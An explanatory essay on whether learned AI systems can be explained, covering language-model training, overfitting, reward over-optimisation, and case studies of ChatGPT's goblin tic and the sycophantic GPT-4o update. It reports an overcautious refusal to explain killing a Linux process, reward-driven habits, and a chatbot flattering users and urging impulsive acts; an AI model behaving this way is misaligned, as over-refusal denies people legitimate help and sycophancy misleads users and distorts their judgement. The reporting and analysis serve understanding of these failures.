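# Whether learned AI systems can be explained to users, and when users need an explanation

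## How a language model is trained, and what an explanation of it could be

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are learned systems, and so are many of the programs that banks, insurers and hospitals use to score people. Explainability is the study of whether and how people can find out why such a system produced a given result. In an ordinary program, people can trace a puzzling output to a line of code that somebody wrote for a reason, but a chatbot has no such line. Its makers chose its training text and how to score its answers. Although they can inspect every number inside it, they usually cannot tell from those numbers why it gave one answer and not another.

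Whether people need an explanation of a model depends on the situation. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the Stanford professor of medicine Nigam Shah remarks that few people who check a weather forecast care how the forecaster's model works; they care whether it will rain. Someone whose loan application a program has rejected has more reason to want to know why. To tell such cases apart, it helps to know what training does to a model and what an explanation of the trained model could consist of.

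### One step of training

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To write an answer, the chatbot software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

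The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage of training, called pre-training. Jurafsky and Martin compare pre-training to a game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and is told the right answer after every miss. For a model, the correction is arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

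Suppose the training text reads "She poured the boiling water into the pot", and the model must predict the last word from only three candidates. It gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, "pot" 0.3 and "mug" 0.2. To get these probabilities, the network first computes a raw score for each word. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The scores here could be −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, since only the differences between them matter.

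The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For language models, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. In this example, it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the model had given "pot" a probability of 1, the loss would have been 0. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct word approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

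The gradient shows, for each score, how fast the loss would rise if that score rose a little. It turns out to be very simple. As the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* derives, it is prediction minus observation, where the observation is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for the others. That makes 0.5 for "cup", 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "pot", and 0.2 for "mug". Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the scores. With a step size of 1:

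| Word | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −1.19 | 0.28 |
| pot (correct) | −1.20 | 0.30 | −0.7 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| mug | −1.61 | 0.20 | 0.2 | −1.81 | 0.15 |

The loss has dropped from 1.20 to 0.57. "Cup" had wrongly claimed the most probability, and it lost the most.

In a real model, the scores depend on the parameters, so training changes the scores by changing the parameters. The training program works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each parameter, a method called backpropagation. The result is a gradient for the whole network. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) explains to students that the gradient "tells us how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss", where a weight is a kind of parameter. Training takes a great many steps, each much smaller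 than those in the example.

Some questions about a model's output are hard to answer even though the training procedure is well understood. The next sentence about boiling water may end in "cup", and its gradient will push the other way. If six in ten such sentences end in "cup" and the rest in "pot", the average loss is lowest when the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.6. The model's output therefore usually reflects the combined effect of many passages rather than any single one. It also depends on chance. A chatbot that draws its words at random using the probabilities in the last column of the table will write "mug" about 15 times in a hundred, and part of the explanation each time is that "mug" happened to be drawn.

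### Overfitting, and how large models depart from the textbook

A model can do well on its training examples because it has fitted their chance details as well as their general patterns. This is called overfitting. Its measure is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, illustrates this with classifiers that sort points into two groups. One has an error of 0.08 on the training points and 0.06 on new ones, so it has not overfitted. Another follows the training points more closely, with an error of 0.01, but its error on new points is 0.13, a gap of 0.12.

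The gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new examples tends to widen as training goes on. In the standard picture, described in the textbook section *Overfitting*, training error keeps falling with each round of gradient descent, while error on new examples falls and then rises, because the model grows more confident in an imperfect account of the data. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports this pattern in language models trained repeatedly on a small set of invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models soon reproduced the documents word for word, while their loss on similar held-out documents fell and then rose.

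Modern networks with far more parameters than training examples can fit their training data with no error and still do well on new data, although the standard picture implies they should do badly. Li and Goldenfeld (2026) recount this in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*. If researchers make a network steadily larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can only just fit every example, and then falls again. This is called double descent. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the overfitting as catastrophic at the peak and "benign" well beyond it.

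Past the peak, infinitely many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and the leading hypothesis is that test error falls again because gradient descent tends to end up at the simpler ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that none of this is special to neural networks, since double descent also appears in linear models, and notes that researchers had described it some three decades before it became famous in 2019.

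Most large language models are far too small to store all their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes. In the paper's experiments, models stored particular texts until they ran out of room, at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, and then began to replace stored detail with general patterns.

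A large model keeps some passages whole and also learns patterns that carry over to new text. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks memorised wrong labels and still generalised, and other work arguing that memorisation is necessary for rare cases. That argument seems right for things like a poem or a person's date of birth, which no general pattern would supply. There is some evidence that memorisation and generalisation are hard to combine. In the experiments in *Too Big to Think* (2025), small models learned rules of arithmetic but could not retain facts, larger ones retained facts but could not extend the rules, and no model did both. These were synthetic tests built to isolate the two abilities, though, and the same paper starts from the observation that large language models show both. A chatbot that recites a paragraph from its training data has memorised it,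 but only its performance on new text can show whether it has overfitted.

### From text predictor to assistant

After pre-training alone, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments like those found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, gave a two-sentence answer with the dates of Bush's two terms and then stopped.

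That further training is called post-training. Developers usually begin by collecting tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a good response, and training the model to predict the response word by word. This step uses the same loss and gradient descent as before, but on different text.

Developers then train the model with reward signals. In the classic version, the model produces two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score for quality. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a method called reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and other tasks with clear right answers, developers can replace the reward model with a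 program that checks the result.

Reward models are trained on cruder choices between answers than one might expect. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from a widely used dataset in which a user asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the chosen one falsely claims that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies. Such data still seem to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. But the score applies to the whole answer and does not record which feature earned it, so a phrase that often appears in well-scored answers can become more common along with whatever the raters actually liked.

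Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. In overfitting, the model does well on the training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at what the reward measures, on new requests as well as old ones, but the reward doesn't quite match what people wanted. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for levels off or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this pattern as a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. Lambert's examples from early chatbots include opening with "Certainly!", apologising too much and flattering the user, though popular accounts tend to call such tics "overfitting".

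Overfitting and over-optimisation overlap somewhat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that overfitting can be treated as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the poor measure is the score on a finite set of examples. A reward model can also overfit the human choices it learned from, and the chatbot then learns to exploit its errors. Lambert describes a test in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the chatbot. After about 150,000 training samples, the chatbot's further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Such a test can reveal the quirks of one reward model, but not a preference that the raters in both halves share, such as a liking for flattery, because both reward models will have learned it. The practical difference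 is that more examples of the same kind help against overfitting, whereas over-optimisation calls for a better measure of what people want, or for less training against the current one.

### Three reasons why a system is opaque

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or cannot understand. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone distinguishes three sources of opacity, which need different remedies.

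A learned system can be opaque for three reasons. The first is secrecy. A company withholds information because it regards it as a trade secret or fears that people would game the system. The remedy is to ask what the specific disclosure would harm. The second is a lack of expertise. A statistician could follow how the system works, but the person it scores and that person's lawyer cannot. An independent expert can help here. The third is complexity that even experts cannot follow. Meta has released the parameters of Llama 3.1, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect all 405 billion of them, but this does not by itself explain why the model produced a particular word. Even then, Cofone insists, engineers can report what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs.

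Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against the resulting refusals won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal documents. People could have seen from the appeal figures that something was wrong, without understanding a neural network.

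Cofone concludes that opacity is a problem of governance, not a fact about technology. The argument is strong for systems like nH Predict but weaker for a chatbot's choice of words, because full disclosure would not remove the third source of opacity.

### Four kinds of explanation

People who ask why a system did something may want quite different things. For example, they might ask why a chatbot refused to tell a user how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. In the exchange that Lambert reproduces, the chatbot declines to give advice on how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". The request became a standard joke about the chatbots of 2023.

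A training explanation would name the data or the reward that gave the model this habit. Lambert gives this kind of explanation when he says that the developers' guidelines for training data struck a balance between safety and usefulness that turned out too cautious. He adds that the cause may lie partly outside training. Chatbot companies also place hidden instructions before the user's text, and some run separate filters that intercept requests before the model receives them.

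A mechanism explanation would trace the internal steps that led from this request to this refusal. As a network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each step, and a mechanism explanation has to show which of them caused the refusal. A good guess is that the word "kill" set it off, and Lambert says the same about refusals of this sort, but confirming this would require looking inside the network.

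The chatbot also gave its own explanation, that ending a process would be unethical. This is a self-explanation, the text a model produces when it gives reasons for its answer. The model produces it in the same way as all its other text. If the user types "why?", the software adds the question to the conversation and the model predicts a likely continuation, word by word. The training described above favours explanations that resemble the example answers or that raters like, but it does not directly favour faithful explanations, which describe what actually produced the output. A self-explanation may still be faithful, but someone has to check whether it is.

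A decision explanation tells a person which facts counted in a decision about them, and how. The Linux user has no use for one, but it would help a patient whose insurer has stopped paying for a nursing home. It may be a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For instance, it might state that the insurer would have kept paying if the patient had not yet been able to climb stairs. Such a statement can be true and useful without describing how the network works inside.

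The patient is also not a user. The insurer's staff used nH Predict, and managers set them a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of its predictions. A chatbot's user who gets a silly refusal can rephrase the request, try another chatbot or look the command up. A person affected by someone else's use of a system often did not choose it, never sees it and can only contest the outcome. Shah likewise thinks careful testing is often enough for a tool that helps a doctor, but wants the law to require a causal explanation when a system automatically denies people loans, bail, housing or job interviews.

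### Five questions for every case

Whether a missing explanation is a real loss depends on the circumstances, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. Who is asking? A developer who wants to repair a fault, a user who is reading an answer and a person whom a decision affects need different kinds of explanation. Shah warns that the wrong kind can even cost an accurate model the trust it deserves.

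2. What would they do with the answer? The Linux user might reword the request, and the patient might appeal. Sometimes the answer would satisfy curiosity and change nothing, which is a fair reason to want it but a weak reason to demand it.

3. Can they check the output itself? Anyone can try out a command or add up a column of figures again. A prediction that a patient will recover in two weeks is much harder to check on the day it arrives.

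4. What does an error cost, and who bears the cost? An odd word costs a moment's irritation. A wrong prediction about nursing care can cost a patient the care, while the insurer saves money.

5. Can anyone give a faithful explanation? For a short formula, yes. For one answer from a large language model, researchers can at present recover parts of the story at best, and the model's own account may not be one of them. Where no faithful explanation exists, people have to rely on something else, such as test results, a second opinion or a right of appeal, or else keep the system out of that decision.

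## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers on unrelated subjects, mostly as metaphors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, eventually traced the habit to one of the reward signals it used in post-training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search.

### The investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff started looking into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before. The rise did not look especially alarming at the time.

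A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time the company found that creature words were concentrated in responses to users who had picked "Nerdy" from ChatGPT's menu of personalities. For these users, the software placed a hidden instruction before the conversation, telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions.

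Those two figures let us compare the rates per response. Nerdy's share of mentions was 66.7 / 2.5, or about 26.7 times its share of responses, while the ratio for all other responses was 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. Some of this is unsurprising, since the instruction asked for playful language. But mentions had also been growing from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

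OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to give higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Because the comparison was within tasks, these answers can't have scored higher merely because the words appeared in easier tasks. They may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI does not give the size of the score difference. These limitations hardly matter for fixing the problem, since the reward was making the words more common either way.

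### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only to conversations with the Nerdy instruction, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without it. To find out why, the company tracked mentions during training both with and without the instruction. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though they could still be far apart, since doubling 78 and 1 gives 156 and 2. The model uses the same parameters for all its conversations, so a training step that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others.

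There is also a slower route, through the training data, which OpenAI describes as a loop of five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step of post-training.
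5. The resulting model produces the word more readily.

Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin and the reward raises that to three. If developers then use this output as example answers for the next model, that model learns from data in which three answers per thousand mention goblins, even if nobody rewards goblins again. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

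GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. That fits the loop well, but OpenAI did not report training the same model again without the reward and counting its mentions of goblins, which would settle the matter.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on two small open models. They wrote a set of example answers that all mentioned goblins, then trained separate copies of each model on them, putting a different instruction in front of the examples for each copy. When the instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other instructions. One model mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that instruction and in 39 per cent under others. When the instruction was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instruction, the habit was mostly limited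 to answers under that sentence, where the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher than under other instructions.

Earlier training affected how far the habit spread. When the model had trained under a handful of other instructions, goblins appeared in only 0.4 per cent of answers outside the trained setting. But if the model had first learned the habit with no instruction, the same training raised that rate from 46 to 68 per cent. It is therefore plausible that reused answers gave the ordinary assistant the habit and further Nerdy training then strengthened it everywhere. However, these models learned from example answers, whereas OpenAI saw the spread while training far larger models with rewards.

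Zhao and colleagues also tried to contain such habits by adding a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no special instruction. When the model was trained under the "helpful assistant" instruction, the penalty cut goblin mentions in other settings from 39 to 4.5 per cent, while the model still mentioned goblins under that instruction. The penalty doesn't target any particular word, so developers could use it before anyone notices a quirk.

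### The fixes

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, he got something much more like a goblin.

For Codex, OpenAI therefore resorted to a written instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces. The model was never to mention goblins, gremlins, the other creatures on OpenAI's list or any animal unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

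### Do human raters like certain words?

The Nerdy reward was built for one style. Many other rewards come from people choosing between two answers, and those people may also favour answers with particular words. This could explain why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate".

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the idea in two steps. They first gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them. One version had only been pre-trained, while the other had also been post-trained. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Post-training has several parts, so this comparison alone cannot establish that human preferences caused the difference.

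In the second step, Juzek and Ward imitated the work of raters. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs that were similar in content and length, but in which one version contained many more of the words that post-training had boosted. They recruited 400 people in Africa and Asia, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked which abstract they preferred. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the boosted words 52.4 per cent of the time.

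That is a tiny preference, but training can enlarge it. In the formula that reward models commonly use, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one over the other, which here is ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.1. Reinforcement learning usually also penalises moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, training has multiplied the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise 2.6 times. With β at 0.02, they rise about 120 times. Real training may not reach that optimum, but a preference too small for raters to notice could still grow into an obvious habit.

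The evidence that raters had this preference is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4 per cent. But its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the result only one and a half standard errors from an even split. Raters also seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise. When the wordier abstract contained it, they chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become conspicuous. If so, these ratings are a poor guide to what raters liked before chatbots made the word famous.

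### "Not X, but Y"

Chatbots also overuse a sentence pattern that rejects one idea to introduce another. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that five commercial models used its Mandarin form 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. Of 307 uses they examined, 1.3 per cent were wrong, but 52.8 per cent were unnecessary. One answer said the footballer Lionel Messi had won the World Cup "not because he finally won", though nobody had suggested this. A language model used as a judge labelled the sentence's logic slightly odd but still preferred it to a plainer version.

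Training seems to reward the "not X, but Y" pattern. Three of the five reward models in the study usually scored it above the same content written as "Y, not X", even when the two versions were rated equal in general quality. In two public collections of preference data, the chosen answers contained the pattern 15 and 27 per cent more often than the rejected ones. It also became more common at each post-training stage of the open models that Peng and colleagues compared. Yet most of those models still used it less than people do, and the researchers say that only controlled retraining could establish the cause.

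Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in papers on language technology. The rate in 2026 was seven times that of 2019, and newer GPT models used the phrase even more often when they wrote such papers from a title and abstract. Here too, raters and open reward models favoured the construction. But when the researchers compared successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, preference training did not make the phrase more common. Peng and colleagues had found a rise at that stage in the same model family, but for a different construction in Mandarin. The evidence doesn't yet show which stage of training is responsible.

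Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that because raters judge one answer at a time, they can reward a flourish without seeing how tiresome it becomes when repeated. I find no direct test of this conjecture, but it fits ChatGPT's goblin mentions too.

 OpenAI likewise remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

### Typical answers and repeated names

Raters also tend to prefer text that feels familiar, which is known as typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tend to favour whichever of two equally correct answers is more probable under a pre-trained model. Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias, because a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

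The formula above shows how training can reduce variety. If an answer's score rises with the logarithm of its original probability, training raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results. Suppose a model would tell three jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring and rescaling gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the most common joke becomes more likely and the other two less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to increase variety without retraining, by asking the model for five jokes with their probabilities and then picking one at random according to those probabilities.

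Typicality bias could well explain why a chatbot keeps telling the same joke, but it is unlikely to explain the goblins, because typical answers rarely mention them. It also doesn't easily explain why chatbot fiction is so strangely uniform. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories and found at least one of 11 words in 88.3 per cent of them. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name that is rare in published fiction.

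One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the words. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3 per cent of stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8 per cent in preference training and 10.9 per cent in reinforcement learning, but it was still far below the share in the model's own stories. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves bland stories like these, but they did not test this. Even with all the data open, they could find where the words occurred but could not explain why the model came to use them so often.

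Suppressing such a habit is easier than explaining it, but can have odd results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared several ways to reduce repeated names, across 20 models and 44,782 stories. The chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name averaged about 7 per cent. A general request to avoid clichéd names did not help. Forbidding each model's 20 most common names cut the figure to under 2 per cent, but other names became common instead. One model began calling characters Hemlock, and the share of English names that appear in official name records fell from 52 to 20 per cent.

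In the best method, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names, and a program chose names it had seldom used before. This reduced repetition to 0.4 per cent but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. The method required only a running count of names, not an explanation of why the model kept using Elias.

### Who needed to know

For most users, the goblin mentions were a small irritation. They were easy to see and rarely made an answer less correct. Knowing about the Nerdy reward would have helped the few users who had chosen that personality, because they could have switched it off. Everyone else mainly needed ChatGPT to stop mentioning goblins. Asking ChatGPT why it mentioned them would not have helped much, because the evidence was in OpenAI's reward scores and usage statistics, which the model could not access during a conversation.

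Users can reduce such habits without an explanation of them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) found in a small Italian test that a one-line instruction cut "not X, but Y" and similar phrasings by half to nearly three-quarters. But users have to notice a habit before they can ask a chatbot to drop it. Goblins are easy to notice, but flattery, which an earlier ChatGPT update also picked up in training, is much harder to spot.

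OpenAI's developers did need the explanation. In November they had counted the goblin mentions but didn't know the cause, and the habit grew over the following releases. The instruction in Codex treated the symptom in one product, but to fix the cause, the developers had to know which reward to remove and which data to clean. An explanation of how training produced the habit was enough, and nobody had to trace the activations behind a particular mention of a goblin. Only OpenAI could produce this explanation, because outsiders cannot see its reward scores or the answers its models write during training.

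## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed on 2 May by a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

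### What changed in training

The update combined several changes to post-training that were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory increased the flattery in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company called this an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away.

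It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The shorter account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the longer one says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, even though it had collected them for years.

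An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, with weight w on thumbs, the candid answer gets 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w, or 0.8 − 0.4w, and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.4w. These are equal when w is 0.375, so training favours flattery once thumbs carry more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

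Suppose the main signal starts with a weight of 3 and the developers add thumbs with a weight of 1. Thumbs then carry 25 per cent of the total weight, and the candid answer still wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Without thumbs, halving the weight of the main signal to 1.5 would not change which answer wins. But with both changes, thumbs carry 1 / 2.5, or 40 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, so a developer who tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

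Even a lead of 0.02 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 2.7 under the formula given earlier for raters' word preferences, with β at 0.02. If thumbs ratings carried half the total weight, the lead would be 0.1, which would multiply the odds by almost 150.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs a new model on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and gives it to a small number of users to compare it with the old one (an A/B test). For this update, the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, and the new reward signal also used thumbs ratings. In the invented example, the flattering answer would have won on thumbs by 0.9 to 0.4. Such a test can show that training has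 made the model more popular, but not whether popularity is a good measure of how good its advice is.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's own guidelines discourage it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and they were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good test results over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

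OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison compared OpenAI's fuller account to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

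### How a reward can first help and then harm

Researchers had measured a related problem three years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to know what happens to the true quality of a model's answers as training pushes harder on an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained language models to please the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score throughout. For reinforcement learning, that score followed the formula

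R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where R is the gain in true quality and d is the distance from the starting model. To get d, they took the average logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is than the starting one to write the answers it now writes, a quantity called the KL divergence, and then its square root. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4. The gain is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, then drops to 1.3 at 8 and almost to zero at 12. In general, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Developers who watch only the smaller reward model's score will not see the decline.

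The rise occurs because answers that score better usually are better. Simple random error in the scores cannot explain the fall. If a score were true quality plus random error, and both varied equally, half of any gain in the score would be a real gain in quality, so the error would slow the improvement but not reverse it. The reward model must therefore also go wrong in other ways, perhaps because training leads to unusual answers that it was not trained to score.

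Later work has confirmed the general pattern, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well there too, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, true quality can rise at most in proportion to d. This accounts for the early rise, but it conflicts with the 2022 formula very close to the starting point, where the formula's slope is infinite. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already said that the formula probably fails there.

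The new result also shows a limit to what more data can do. With M comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, would raise it by only about 40 per cent if the law held exactly. Their results fitted the law closely, although they picked the best of many existing answers instead of training a model, and again used a reward model in place of a human judge.

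It isn't clear how far this applies to GPT-4o. OpenAI published no such curve, and it describes changing what the reward measured, not just training too much on an old reward. The finding about more data may not apply either, because in these experiments the judge that defined true quality also made every comparison, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users, who may like an answer that is bad for them.

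### What flattery does to users' judgement

People seem to rate chatbots lower for being candid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of a chatbot that differed only in their hidden instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first gave correct answers 81.9 per cent of the time, the unmodified version 59.6 per cent and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two flattering versions did not get significantly better ratings than the unmodified one. When participants used the chatbot for feedback on their emails, the accurate version did not lead to significantly better writing.

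Flattery can do more harm when people ask about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The study had no neutral chatbot, however, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery.

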